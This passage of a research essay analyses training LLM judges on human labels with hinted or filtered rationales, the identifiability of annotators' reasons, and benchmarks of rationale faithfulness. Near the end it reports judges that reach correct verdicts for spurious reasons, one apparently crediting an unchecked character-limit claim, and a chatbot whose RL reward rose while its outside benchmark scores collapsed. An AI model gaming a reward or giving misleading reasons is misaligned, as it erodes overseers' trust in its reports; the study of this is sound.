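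STaR also had a smaller budget. It ran for ten rounds and generated at most two texts per case in each, or no more than 150,000 texts on GSM8K, less than a quarter of what the other methods used. More rounds might not have helped, since the texts changed little from one round to the next. However, only TRICE and rejection sampling were matched on compute per step, so the STaR rows do not show how it compares at equal compute.

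### Human ratings

The experiments of Lee and colleagues are closer to our question because people supplied the labels. The team trained five small models (Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen models with roughly 1, 3 and 7 billion) to write a rationale and then a score. In one dataset, HelpSteer2, annotators rated chatbot responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. In the other, Summarize from Feedback, annotators rated summaries of online posts from 1 to 7 on four attributes. The models had 2,000 training cases and five rounds, and a prediction counted as accurate only if it equalled the human score.

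That gives 25 combinations of model and attribute on HelpSteer2 and 20 on Summarize from Feedback. PPS had the highest accuracy in 22 of the 25 and 15 of the 20. The main runs compared it with STaR and with rejection sampling limited to a single draw. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HelpSteer2, Lee and colleagues also tried budgets of three and five draws:

| Attribute | Untrained (%) | 1 draw (%) | 3 draws (%) | 5 draws (%) | STaR (%) | PPS (%) |
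|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 30.4 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 34.3 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| Correctness | 28.3 | 26.6 | 28.0 | 27.9 | 40.5 | 43.9 |
| Coherence | 36.8 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 37.6 | 62.7 | 67.6 |
| Verbosity | 23.1 | 42.8 | 56.2 | 58.4 | 59.0 | 59.0 |

Complexity, the fifth attribute, went from 15.9% to 22.7% with one draw, 40.4% with five and 51.6% with PPS.

On three attributes, a single draw left the model slightly worse than no training. Five draws nearly closed a 16-point gap to PPS on verbosity, but recovered only 3 of 33 points on coherence and hardly any on correctness. Extra draws probably helped so little on those two because the model kept giving the same wrong score to the same cases. If every case had the same chance of a match, a model that is right 37% of the time would match about nine cases in ten within five tries, and five draws should have helped more.

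### What each kept rationale costs

We can work out the generation cost for a model that matches the label with probability *p* unaided and *h* with the hint. With a budget of *M* draws, rejection sampling makes (1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*)/*p* draws per case on average. STaR makes 2 − *p*, and PPS makes one. For illustrative values of *p* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.8:

| Sampler | Draws per case | Share of cases kept |
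|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, 1 draw | 1 | 0.30 |
| Rejection sampling, 5 draws | 2.8 | 0.83 |
| STaR | 1.7 | 0.86 |
| PPS | 1 | 0.80 |

STaR keeps *p* + (1 − *p*)*h* of the cases, which is never less than *h*. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' observation that STaR always had more training data than PPS, though it usually did worse. The amount of data therefore can't be why PPS beat STaR, although it may be a large part of why both beat rejection sampling.

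The formulas also show that the main runs compare PPS and rejection sampling fairly on generation compute, since one unaided draw takes as much compute to generate as one hinted draw. The single-draw limit is still a handicap when testing how well exact sampling can do. PPS uses more compute for fine-tuning because it has more texts to train on. Five unaided draws take up to five times as much generation compute as one hinted draw, yet they gave lower accuracy on every attribute.

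More labelled cases can substitute for more draws. With 4,000 cases and one draw each, rejection sampling reached 37.1% on complexity and 56.5% on verbosity. With 2,000 cases and up to three draws each, it reached 37.9% and 56.2%. Human labels usually cost much more than machine-written rationales, so a developer would rather pay for more draws than for more labels.

### How firm is the ranking?

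Lee and colleagues report each method's best accuracy over the rounds, chosen using the test data. This makes every number somewhat too high. It doesn't necessarily favour one method, but methods whose accuracy varies more from round to round gain more from it.

The count of 22 out of 25 is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 25 comparisons aren't independent. All five models learned from the same ratings, and the attributes describe the same responses. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the dataset, reports a correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness. A quirk in the data or the prompt could change the outcome of many comparisons at once.

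In 12 of its 22 wins, PPS led the runner-up by less than one point. If the test set had 2,000 cases, as in the first version of the paper, an accuracy of about 40% has a standard error of 1.1 points. Even the untrained Qwen model's accuracy on correctness varies between 27.9% and 28.4% across the paper's tables.

Changing the training set can reverse the order of the top two samplers, STaR and PPS. With 1,000 cases, STaR beat PPS on three of the five attributes, including coherence (58.9% against 55.4%) and verbosity (39.9% against 36.7%). With 4,000 cases, PPS beat STaR on four.

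The wording of the hint mattered more than the choice between STaR and PPS. When Lee and colleagues replaced the original instruction with "The score of the response should be" followed by the score, and an instruction not to output the hint, PPS fell from 67.6% to 58.9% on coherence, below STaR's 62.7% with the original wording. With the new wording alone, without the instruction not to output the hint, PPS scored 64.6%. They take this as a sign that precise instructions about how to use the label work better than simply stating it. On complexity, however, both plainer hints raised PPS by more than a point. PPS beat STaR on all five attributes under each wording, so the ranking has some support beyond one prompt.

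The advantage over unaided sampling is much more certain. The gap on coherence is 33 points with one draw and 30 with five, which is far too large to be explained by noise or the choice of round. It is harder to tell what the model learned that produced this gap.

### How much can a judge gain by learning which scores are common?

Annotators don't use the five scores equally often. A model could raise its accuracy by learning that most responses get a 4 for coherence, without getting better at telling coherent responses from muddled ones.

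Wang and colleagues give the mean and standard deviation of each attribute. For coherence, the mean is 3.64 out of 4 and the standard deviation is 0.65. If the scores are whole numbers, between about 69% and 73% of them must be 4s. At the low end of that range, the rest are nearly all 3s with a handful of 0s, and at the high end they are split between 3s and 2s. A judge that gave every response a 4 would therefore be right about 69 to 73% of the time, provided that the test cases resemble the dataset as a whole.

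PPS scored between 65.5% and 71.4% on coherence across the five models. So after five rounds of training with written rationales, the judges were about as accurate as a rule that ignores the response.

For the other attributes, the same method gives only a minimum. The table shows this minimum beside the results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last column shows how well the annotators agreed with each other after Wang and colleagues cleaned the data. Agreement is measured by weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

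| Attribute | Accuracy of always giving one score (%) | Untrained (%) | PPS (%) | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | at least 30 (always 4) | 30.4 | 37.7 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | at least 37 (always 4) | 28.3 | 43.9 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 69–73 (always 4) | 36.8 | 67.6 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | at least 42 (always 2) | 15.9 | 51.6 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | at least 42 (always 2) | 23.1 | 59.0 | 0.55 |

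A constant answer would achieve at least 26 of the 36 points that PPS gained on complexity and at least 9 of the 16 it gained on correctness. Real learning could account for the most on verbosity, up to about 16 points beyond what a constant answer would achieve. For helpfulness, the lower bound on a constant answer's accuracy is no higher than the untrained model's accuracy, so we can't use it to determine how much of the 7-point gain came from common scores.

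The pattern of gains is also the opposite of what we would expect if the models were learning the annotators' judgement. The gains are largest on coherence, complexity and verbosity, where annotators agreed least with each other, and smallest on helpfulness and correctness, where they agreed most. Scores on the first three attributes also vary less, with standard deviations all below 0.8, against 1.27 for the other two.

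These results don't prove that the trained judges give the same score to everything. A judge can be right 68% of the time by always answering 4, or by making distinctions that are correct about as often as they are wrong. Exact-match accuracy can't distinguish these cases, but a table of predicted against recorded scores could, as could a measure such as weighted kappa, which is zero for a judge that always gives the same score.

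The summaries show a similar pattern. On coherence, PPS raised all five models from between 5% and 17% to between 73% and 77%. Models of such different sizes are unlikely to have all acquired nearly the same skill in judging prose. A simpler explanation is a shared ceiling set by the frequency of the most common score, but confirming this would require the actual score frequencies. On overall helpfulness and coverage of the post, every model stayed below 30% with every method, where uniform guessing gives 14%.

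*Human-Residual Steering* (2026), a paper on matching judges' predictions to the spread of human scores, adds a warning about averages. In its tests on HelpSteer2, training worsened the predictions for 71 to 84% of the quarter of items that the untrained judge had predicted best, depending on the method. Some worsening is inevitable for items selected this way, because the judge's success on them was partly luck. But the same result would also appear if training pulled all the predictions towards the usual scores, including those that had rightly departed from them.

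### Why a biased sampler can win on ratings

An invented example shows how a hint could produce these gains. Suppose that 70% of responses have the label 4 and the rest have the label 3. An untrained judge gives the label 3 nine times out of ten, regardless of the response. It is right 34% of the time, close to the real Qwen model's accuracy on coherence.

With one unaided draw, the filter keeps 90% of the cases labelled 3 and only 10% of the cases labelled 4. The judge then trains on data in which 3, the score it already gives most often, is heavily overrepresented. With the hint, the filter keeps every case, assuming the hint always works.

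| Sampler | Share of cases kept | Share of 4s among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unaided draw | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 5 unaided draws | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Hinted draw | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The hinted texts have the true frequencies, so after one round, a judge trained on them will be right 70% of the time if it gives its most probable score. In this example, distorted reasons don't reduce accuracy, but the skewed mix of cases from a small unaided budget does.

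This disadvantage is temporary in principle. If the judge fitted its kept data completely in every round, single unaided draws would multiply its odds of writing a 4 by 7/3 each time, and it would pass the hinted judge's 70% in the fourth round. The real models made only one pass over the kept data per round, with a low learning rate, and after five rounds the one-draw judge hadn't started to improve on coherence. The result of Lee and colleagues therefore applies to short training runs and doesn't show that unaided sampling would lose in a long one.

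STaR keeps every case in this example too, so the mix of scores can't explain why PPS did better than STaR on coherence and correctness. Zelikman and colleagues remarked that a model learns less from texts to which it already assigns high probability, which may explain the difference. STaR trains on such texts when the unaided attempt succeeds, whereas PPS generates every text from the hinted prompt.

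There is also evidence that common scores do not fully explain PPS's advantage. The first version of the paper, from December 2025, used multiple-choice questions (ARC, MMLU and OpenBookQA) instead of ratings, with two 3-billion-parameter models. PPS again had the highest accuracy, ahead of STaR and of rejection sampling with five draws. If these tests spread the correct answers evenly over the four positions, knowing which option is common does not help, so the hint must have helped in some other way. Lee and colleagues point to the rationales, which became shorter and more focused. When asked how a broken bone heals, the untrained model went through the four options, called cell division unlikely and chose "adaptation". The trained model described how new tissue forms and then chose cell division.

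This fits the finding of Jungseob Lee and colleagues that hinted rationales did little harm on multiple-choice tests and great harm on mathematics.

Neither group tested pairwise preferences, the case of the Mars annotator. If the developer shuffles the order of the two responses, each label is right about half the time, so a judge gains nothing by learning which label is common. The unaided judge also matches the label often enough that the filter drops few cases. With *p* = 0.55, four draws miss only 4% of them. The hint therefore loses most of the two advantages it has on ratings, and we should expect PPS to have a much smaller lead on preferences than on coherence scores. Rejection sampling with a few draws takes little enough compute on preferences to be the sensible baseline.

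## How much can a label reveal about the reason behind it?

A preference label has only two values, so a rationale can match it by luck. Suppose that 60% of a judge's drafts are sound, and that these match the annotator's label 90% of the time. In the other 40%, the judge guesses and writes a rationale to fit the guess. Out of 100 drafts, the filter keeps 54 sound ones and 20 guesses, so guesses make up 27% of the kept rationales. If the label is one of five equally likely scores, a guess matches one time in five, and their share falls to 13%.

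The scores have to be equally likely, which was not true of coherence in HelpSteer2, where about 70% of scores were 4s. Multiple-choice questions have a milder version of this problem. Zelikman and colleagues note that simple heuristics such as similarity of meaning reach about 30% accuracy on five-way commonsense questions without any reasoning. The table keeps the 60:40 split of drafts and changes only the label. The figure for a free numerical answer is illustrative.

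| Kind of label | Chance that a guess matches | Guesses among kept rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Free numerical answer | 0.001 | 0.07% |
| Five equally likely options | 0.20 | 13% |
| Five options, guessed with a heuristic | 0.30 | 18% |
| Two-way preference | 0.50 | 27% |
| Five scores, one of which fits 70% of cases | 0.70 | 34% |

Some developers of mathematical reasoning models discard questions whose answers are too easy to guess. The Kimi Team's technical report *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes a training set that excludes multiple-choice and true/false questions. For the remaining questions, the team asked a model to guess the answer without reasoning, and dropped any question it got right within eight tries. A preference pair has only two possible labels, so eight random guesses would include the right one 99.6% of the time, and this test would reject almost every pair.

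Free answers are safer, but a model can still reach them without a valid argument. It can guess a value and check whether it fits, and *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that a reward for the final answer does not distinguish such a guess from a derived answer. Some questions also ask for less than the full result, which hides mistakes. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives the example of a model that finds *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for |*x*|. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports 24 correct answers with an error in the reasoning, two of which had no valid argument behind them. One of those two questions asked, among other things, whether a quantity in a model of a violin goes up or down, and the other asked how many values lie below 14. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*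 (2022), people checked a 62-billion-parameter model's correct answers to competition problems and estimated that about 8% had faulty reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level. A preference question asks only which response is better, so it can hide more mistakes than any of these.

Repeated training removes most guesses if sound reasoning carries over from case to case. With two-way labels, sound drafts pass the filter 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as often as guesses. If each newly trained model produces sound drafts and guesses in the same proportions as the kept set, guesses fall from 40% of drafts to 27% after one round and 3.4% after five. This requires some sound reasoning at the start. Zelikman and colleagues say that the model must perform above chance before training for the first round to succeed, and they couldn't get GPT-2, an older and smaller model, to improve even at arithmetic.

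### Two criteria that usually agree

It is harder to filter out a rationale that reasons well from a criterion the annotator did not use. Suppose that accuracy and length favour the same response in 80% of pairs. The annotator goes by accuracy and clicks on the wrong response 10% of the time. The judge always cites one of the two criteria and applies it correctly. Out of 100 pairs, the filter then keeps:

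| Pairs | Number | Kept if the judge cites accuracy | Kept if the judge cites length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria agree | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| Criteria conflict | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 74 |

Rationales that cite accuracy pass the filter at a rate of 0.90, and those that cite length pass at 0.74. One round of filtering therefore multiplies the odds of accuracy over length by 0.90/0.74, or 1.22. A judge that started out citing each criterion half the time would cite accuracy 55% of the time after one round. If each refitted judge cites the criteria in the same proportions as the rationales that were kept, the five rounds that Lee and colleagues ran would multiply the odds by only 2.7. Ten rounds would multiply them by about 7, and the same judge would then cite accuracy 88% of the time. A judge that started out citing length nine times as often as accuracy would still cite length more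 often after ten rounds.

The odds shift only because of the 20 pairs on which the criteria conflict. On the other 80, a rationale that cites length passes exactly when one that cites accuracy does, so those labels leave the odds unchanged. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such agreement, in which two OpenAI models both preferred the set of advertisements that the label favoured, one because the slogans kept to the character limit and the other partly because of the emoji.

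Filtering by label agreement cannot separate criteria that agree on every pair in the data. Both kinds of rationale pass at the same rate, so each round multiplies the odds by 1, and more labels of the same kind would not help. Statisticians call this *non-identifiability*. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a preference model as identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of its preferences contains enough information to recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour. If two criteria agreed on every pair that anyone could write, it would hardly matter which one the judge used. But a real dataset covers only some pairs, and criteria that agree on all of those may disagree on the next one. This is a danger if a developer tunes a chatbot on the judge's verdicts, because the chatbot may learn to write long, inaccurate answers that were absent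 from the training data.

HelpSteer2 comes close to this situation, since its scores for helpfulness and correctness nearly always rise and fall together. Few of its responses are helpful but incorrect, or correct but unhelpful, and those few provide nearly all the evidence for telling the two qualities apart.

When two criteria fit the labels equally well, their posterior odds equal their prior odds, but reinforcement learning can exaggerate those odds. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model training with GRPO as a competition between recurring ways of reasoning. They find that among those that earn the same reward, the one most probable at the start eventually takes over. A judge that began by citing length slightly more often than accuracy would end up citing only length, even though length fit the labels no better than accuracy did.

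### How evidence passes from one case to another

Someone who saw those 100 labels and knew that one annotator had used a single criterion for all of them would favour accuracy far more strongly than the filter does. Each label on a conflicting pair multiplies the odds by 9 (0.9/0.1) in favour of the criterion it fits. With 18 labels for accuracy and 2 for length, the odds in favour of accuracy grow by a factor of 9¹⁶, or nearly two quadrillion, compared with 1.22 for a round of filtering on the same labels.

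The difference comes from the model *x* → *z* → *y*, which gives each case its own rationale. The posterior over *z* for one case uses only that case's label. The model doesn't represent the fact that the same woman also labeled the next case, or that people tend to judge by the same standards from one hour to the next.

Evidence can therefore accumulate only through the model's weights, which all the cases share. Fine-tuning on the 18 conflicting pairs where accuracy won makes the judge more likely to cite accuracy on those pairs, and we hope it also does so on the Mars pair, where accuracy and length agree. The calculation above assumed perfect transfer, since it gave the judge a single rate of citing accuracy for all pairs. But a large network could learn to cite accuracy where the criteria conflict and still cite length everywhere else. Such a judge would match 90% of the labels, the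 same as one that always cited accuracy, so the filter would not push it to change.

### Mistaken labels

When an annotator clicks on the wrong response, the filter discards sound rationales and keeps those that favor the wrong response. In the first example, sound drafts matched the label 90% of the time. Suppose they always identify the better response and miss only because 10% of the labels are mistaken. If the judge writes one draft for each of 100 cases, the filter discards 6 sound drafts because of mistaken labels and keeps 2 guesses that happen to match a mistaken label.

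Only two of the 74 rationales are bad, but a developer who reruns the prompt until an answer matches the label gets a rationale for each of the ten mistaken labels. All ten are guesses, and the share of guesses in the kept set rises from 27% to 32.5%.

The choice between these two ways of sampling also affects how often the judge cites accuracy rather than length. If the developer pools all the matches, the judge moves towards citing accuracy every time. If the developer keeps one match per case with no limit on draws, the judge settles at citing accuracy 90% of the time and length 10%. It continues to cite length only because of the two mistaken labels on conflicting pairs, which it can't match any other way.

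Random errors slow training without changing where it leads. Rad and colleagues measure a noisy check by *J*, the rate at which it passes good outputs minus the rate at which it passes bad ones. In their model of GRPO, the share of bad outputs shrinks to zero when *J* is positive, drifts when *J* is zero and grows until it dominates when *J* is negative. They tested this by adding noise to the rewards while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python programming tasks. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. For sound drafts against guesses, *J* is 0.4 with two-way labels and 0.7 with five equally likely scores. For accuracy against length, it is only 0.16. That last figure would be 0.08 if the annotator erred 30% of the time, and zero at 50%.

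Systematic errors are more serious. Suppose tired annotators choose the longer response on 60% of the conflicting pairs, although they mean to judge by accuracy and would correct themselves if someone pointed out the mistake. Rationales that cite accuracy now pass the filter with probability 0.80 and those that cite length with probability 0.84, so each round moves the judge towards length. The result would be the same if the annotators had chosen those responses because they like long answers.

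### Annotators with different criteria

Developers usually pool labels from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is missing from the data, such as the annotator's identity or whether she was told to judge helpfulness or harmlessness. The criteria behind the labels can vary with this context even if each annotator is consistent.

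Suppose that 70% of annotators judge by accuracy and 30% by length, and nobody makes mistakes. Rationales that cite accuracy pass the filter 94% of the time, and those that cite length pass 86% of the time. If the developer pools all matches, the judge gradually stops citing length, which is the minority's reason. If the developer instead keeps one match per case, the judge settles at the true 70:30 split. This is a reason to prefer the second method, separate from how it handles hard cases. Even then, on a pair where the criteria agree, the judge cites the criteria 70:30 for every annotator, although each annotator uses only one of them.

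The 10% of labels that I treated as slips could also come from a minority who judge by length. On conflicting pairs, the two explanations predict the same 18:2 split. They differ only where the criteria agree, because slips produce labels there that neither criterion explains, and a minority with its own criterion does not. Those are exactly the labels for which the judge can't write a matching rationale, so the filter drops them and the evidence goes with them. (A real judge would probably find some third reason, such as politeness, and the filter would keep that.)

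Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what anonymous two-way labels can establish about a single pair. They describe the annotators with three quantities. The average preference, μ, runs from −1 to 1. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance between people in their average answers. The third, α, is the share of responses that would be a tie, a refusal or "can't compare" if the form allowed it. They assume that people in this third group flip a fair coin when the form forces a choice. The labels determine μ and nothing else, and any combination of the other two is possible as long as

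$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

An even split on a pair has μ = 0. It could mean that everyone is undecided and answers at random (τ = 0, α = 0), that half the annotators firmly prefer one response and half firmly prefer the other (τ = 1, α = 0), or that nobody has a preference (τ = 0, α = 1). A developer would want to respond differently to each case, but can't tell them apart from anonymous two-way data, however much is collected. This concerns only whether people differ, which is an easier question than what their criteria are. Recovering separate groups from pooled comparisons is also hard. According to *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022), statisticians don't fully understand when it is possible, even for standard models such as Bradley–Terry.

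### Choices alone do not determine preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general limit. Their observer has much better data than ours and already knows a person's *policy* π, which is what the person would do in every situation. The observer is trying to infer the person's *reward function* *R*, a numerical description of what she wants. A *planner* *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner with *p*(*R*) = π. The proof is a single example, the planner that ignores *R* and always produces π.

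Our annotator may want accurate answers and usually succeed in choosing them, or she may want inaccurate answers and be very bad at choosing them. In the rival-criteria example, I assumed that she goes by accuracy with a 10% error rate. If I had assumed that she goes by inaccuracy with a 90% error rate, I would have predicted the same labels on every pair, including the conflicting ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second account, far-fetched as it seems, if simplicity means the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program, so an account in which a person wants the opposite of what she seems to want is about as simple as the original. The simplest accounts include one in which she wants nothing and just does what she does, and one in which she is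 perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that a realistic account would be longer, because it would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number sways her and why it does so more for chocolate than for wine. The results depend on a "reasonable" choice of programming language.

They conclude that observation alone can't supply the *normative assumptions* an observer needs, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

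A language model that writes rationales has learned many such assumptions from human text. It will hardly ever write "B is more accurate, so A is better", so the prior makes a perverse annotator very unlikely even before any filtering by label. I think this largely solves the extreme version of the problem for preference data, but the moderate version remains. An annotator who picks the longer, wrong answer may like length or may have missed the error, and the judge will choose between these explanations based on what people usually write about such choices.

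### Which labels would narrow the reasons down?

The rival-criteria calculation is a reason to choose pairs on which the criteria conflict. If the question is how many moons Mars has, one response could be "Two." and the other "Mars has one moon, Phobos, which Asaph Hall discovered in 1877." An annotator who goes by accuracy will pick the first, and one who prefers longer responses will pick the second. The table shows how much the odds that the annotator goes by accuracy rather than length change with the share of conflicting pairs, at the same 10% error rate.

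| Share of pairs that conflict | Odds multiplied by, after one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1.22 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 1.80 | 357 |
| 100% | 9 | 3.5 billion |

One round on conflicting pairs alone shifts the odds more than ten rounds on the usual mix. Annotators will probably make more mistakes on such pairs, because each response has something in its favour, but even at a 30% error rate, a round multiplies the odds by 2.3. The main difficulty is that the developer must think of the rival criteria in advance. For example, the pair above can distinguish a preference for accuracy from a preference for length, but it can't distinguish a preference for accuracy from a dislike of being told about Asaph Hall.

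Finer labels help because two criteria that favour the same response may still lead to different scores. Suppose accuracy and length would give a response the same score out of five half the time, and the annotator's errors, still 10%, are spread evenly over the other scores. Rationales that cite length then pass the filter 46% of the time, and one round multiplies the odds that a rationale cites accuracy rather than length by 1.9. If the finer scale raised the error rate to 40%, the factor would still be 1.7, but the filter would keep far fewer rationales.

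These figures assume that people use the scale in the same way, and they may not. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* describes two people who rank three films identically, one with scores of 1, 4 and 7 and the other with 7, 8 and 9. A filter that requires the exact score would treat them as having different opinions. *When Less Is More* (2025) shows that graded comparisons can be worse than two-way ones for recovering a ranking. In the model it analyses, the reported strength doesn't depend on how far apart the two items are, so summing the strengths only adds noise.

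Several labels from one annotator on the same pair would show whether disagreement comes from differences between people or from each person's uncertainty. If 70% of labels on a pair favour A, two different annotators will disagree 42% of the time, whether everyone is equally unsure or 70% firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B. An annotator asked twice will disagree with herself 42% of the time in the first case and never in the second. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these two rates of disagreement is always τ/2. An option to abstain reveals α directly, and the two measurements together determine all three quantities. However, an annotator who remembers her first answer may simply repeat it, which would make her preference look firm even if she was unsure.

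The method also needs many labels. Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data, with 512 anonymous labels for each pair and up to 64 repeats. It would be cheaper to collect one annotator's labels on many different pairs. *One for All* (2022), on learning many users' preferences at once, finds that success depends on how many comparisons each user makes and which items they compare. In our example, if an annotator makes errors 10% of the time, the majority of her labels on five conflicting pairs is enough to tell with 99% confidence whether she goes by accuracy or length. With the usual mix of pairs, she would need to label about 25 to get five that conflict.

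The developer can give the judge this information by adding the annotator's choices on other pairs to the case *x*. The prior then becomes *p*(*z*|*x*, her other choices), and one of her labels can affect how the judge explains another without a change to the weights. If the added choices include "Two.", the judge has some reason to cite accuracy when it explains her choice on the original Mars pair, where the label alone could not settle the reason.

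## Do rationales that match the label match the annotators' reasons?

Rationales that match the label only partly match the annotators' reasons, according to two studies from February 2026 that compared judges' rationales with reasons annotators had written down. In one study, the best model recovered about two fifths of the annotators' points. Training a judge on labels alone usually made the match worse. Both studies' measures of the match have weaknesses, partly because annotators may not know why they chose as they did.

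Earlier work had only touched on the question. Zelikman and colleagues took 50 commonsense questions that their model answered correctly both before and after STaR training. Each question had three explanations of the right answer, written by the untrained model, the trained model and a person working on an older dataset. Twenty crowdworkers each saw ten of the questions and ranked the explanations by how well they justified the answer. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the untrained model's (p = 0.039). If that means odds of 1.3 to 1, the trained model's explanation ranked higher in about 57% of the comparisons, a modest improvement.

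The workers were also 74% more likely to prefer the trained model's rationales to the human ones (p < 0.001). Zelikman and colleagues think this shows how hard it is to get good explanations out of people, not that the model reasons at a human level. Some of the human rationales were poor. For example, one person who was asked for the opposite of remembering justified "forgetting" with "Health complications."

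Whether a crowdworker finds an explanation convincing tells us little about why someone else chose the label. The test also compared average quality, and some bad rationales still passed the filter. In one example, the question was what a small dog is likely to be barking up as a squirrel runs up to its home. The model correctly answered "tree", but the reason it gave was that squirrels are not small dogs.

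Phan and colleagues measured whether their models got the right answer and state that they did not formally evaluate the reasoning. They noticed some right answers with wrong reasons, but these didn't seem to stop the model from improving on most tasks. Wrong reasons may be acceptable in a model that solves word problems, but they matter more in a judge whose rationales a developer plans to read. Phan and colleagues also warn that many users may take the mere existence of a rationale as evidence that the answer is true.

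### Counting the reasons that a judge recovers

To compare a judge's reasons with the annotators', one needs annotators who wrote theirs down. HelpSteer3, a dataset of expert preferences, includes such comments. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team (not the group behind HelpSteer2) built a benchmark from it with 1,000 cases, a quarter each from general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. It works like this:

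1. GPT-5 splits the annotators' comments on a case into separate points and drops vague or repeated ones. Wang and colleagues keep cases with three to seven points, and the average is 4.37.
2. The judge lists its five most important reasons and then gives its verdict.
3. Another language model pairs each human point with at most one of the judge's reasons and scores the match from 0 to 1.

*Rationale consistency* is the average share of the human points that the judge recovers. If case *k* has *H*ₖ human points and the best pairing has a total score of *S*ₖ, then over *N* cases

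$$\text{rationale consistency}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

Because each reason can match only one point, a judge can't cover several points with one broad remark.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models released over the previous year, and the best scored around 0.4 on rationale consistency, or roughly 1.7 points out of 4.4. Stronger models generally scored higher, so newer ones may do better. Label accuracy did not predict this score well. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

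The advertisement example shows how this can happen. The user wanted slogans for a product called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress and a "count limit" of 100. The human experts preferred response B, but they criticized both responses. Response A never names the product, uses hashtags, and exceeds 100 characters if the hashtags count, while response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Both o3 and o3-mini also chose B. o3 gave three of the experts' four points, including A's length and the missing name, but o3-mini gave none of them. It praised the emoji and the clear labels. It also credited B for stating that its slogans were under 100 characters, apparently without checking, and noted that A "does not reference character count".

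Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", a term used elsewhere for a model that hides its goals from its trainers. Hidden goals aren't needed to explain these results, because o3-mini may simply have focused on the wrong things.

The matching step looks reliable, since the scores hardly changed when DeepSeek-R1 did the matching instead of a Qwen model (R² = 0.983). Models also ranked similarly on a second benchmark of 207 creative-writing pairs with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85).

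The list of human points is the weaker part. GPT-5 had instructions to keep only problems or errors and to remove subjective comments. In one case, a user insisted that a British politician had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. An annotator preferred the second response because it was "less subjective", and GPT-5 dropped that comment as a subjective evaluation. If that was the annotator's real reason, the benchmark no longer contains it, and a judge that gave the same reason would get no credit.

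The list also contains points that can't be reasons for the choice. For example, o3 earned credit for mentioning the missing message in the slogans, which is a fault in B, the response the experts preferred. The score therefore partly measures whether a judge notices the same faults as people do, whether or not those faults support the choice.

Finally, the points for one case can come from several annotators. A judge that reproduced one annotator's reasons perfectly would still miss the points that only the others made. We can't say how bad 0.4 is without knowing what fraction of one annotator's points another annotator recovers, and that fraction could be well below 1.

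### Spurious correctness

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, use a yes-or-no check instead of a count. The team, from the AI company StepFun and Tsinghua University, starts with a reference rationale for each case. Gemini 3 Pro picks out the decisive factors in the reference and checks whether the judge's rationale identifies them. If it mentions only other things, or stays vague, it fails. *Spurious correctness* is then

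$$\frac{\text{cases where the verdict matches the label but the rationale fails the check}}{\text{cases where the verdict matches the label}}$$

In one illustration, a user feels terrible after freezing during a presentation. Response A is kind and lists some advice. Response B explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The judge prefers A because its bullet points are easy to scan, while the reference rationale is A's empathy. The judge's verdict is right, but its rationale counts as spurious.

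On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, judges with similar label accuracy differed greatly on this measure:

| Judge | Label accuracy (%) | Spurious correctness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 76.0 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 77.5 | 29.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 |

Lai and colleagues conclude that models that reason at length before answering produce fewer spurious rationales. This holds for the GPT-5, Claude and small Qwen models they compared, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse with thinking on (29.5%) than off (24.9%).

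The last two rows of the table matter most for training chatbots. RRM-32B is a specialised generative reward model, and Qwen3-14B is a general model that Lai and colleagues prompted to judge. They trained the same chatbot, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning with each judge. The chatbot received a reward of +1 when the judge rated its response above a fixed reference response and −1 otherwise. Rewards rose steadily under both judges, but the chatbot's average score on eight outside benchmarks improved from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

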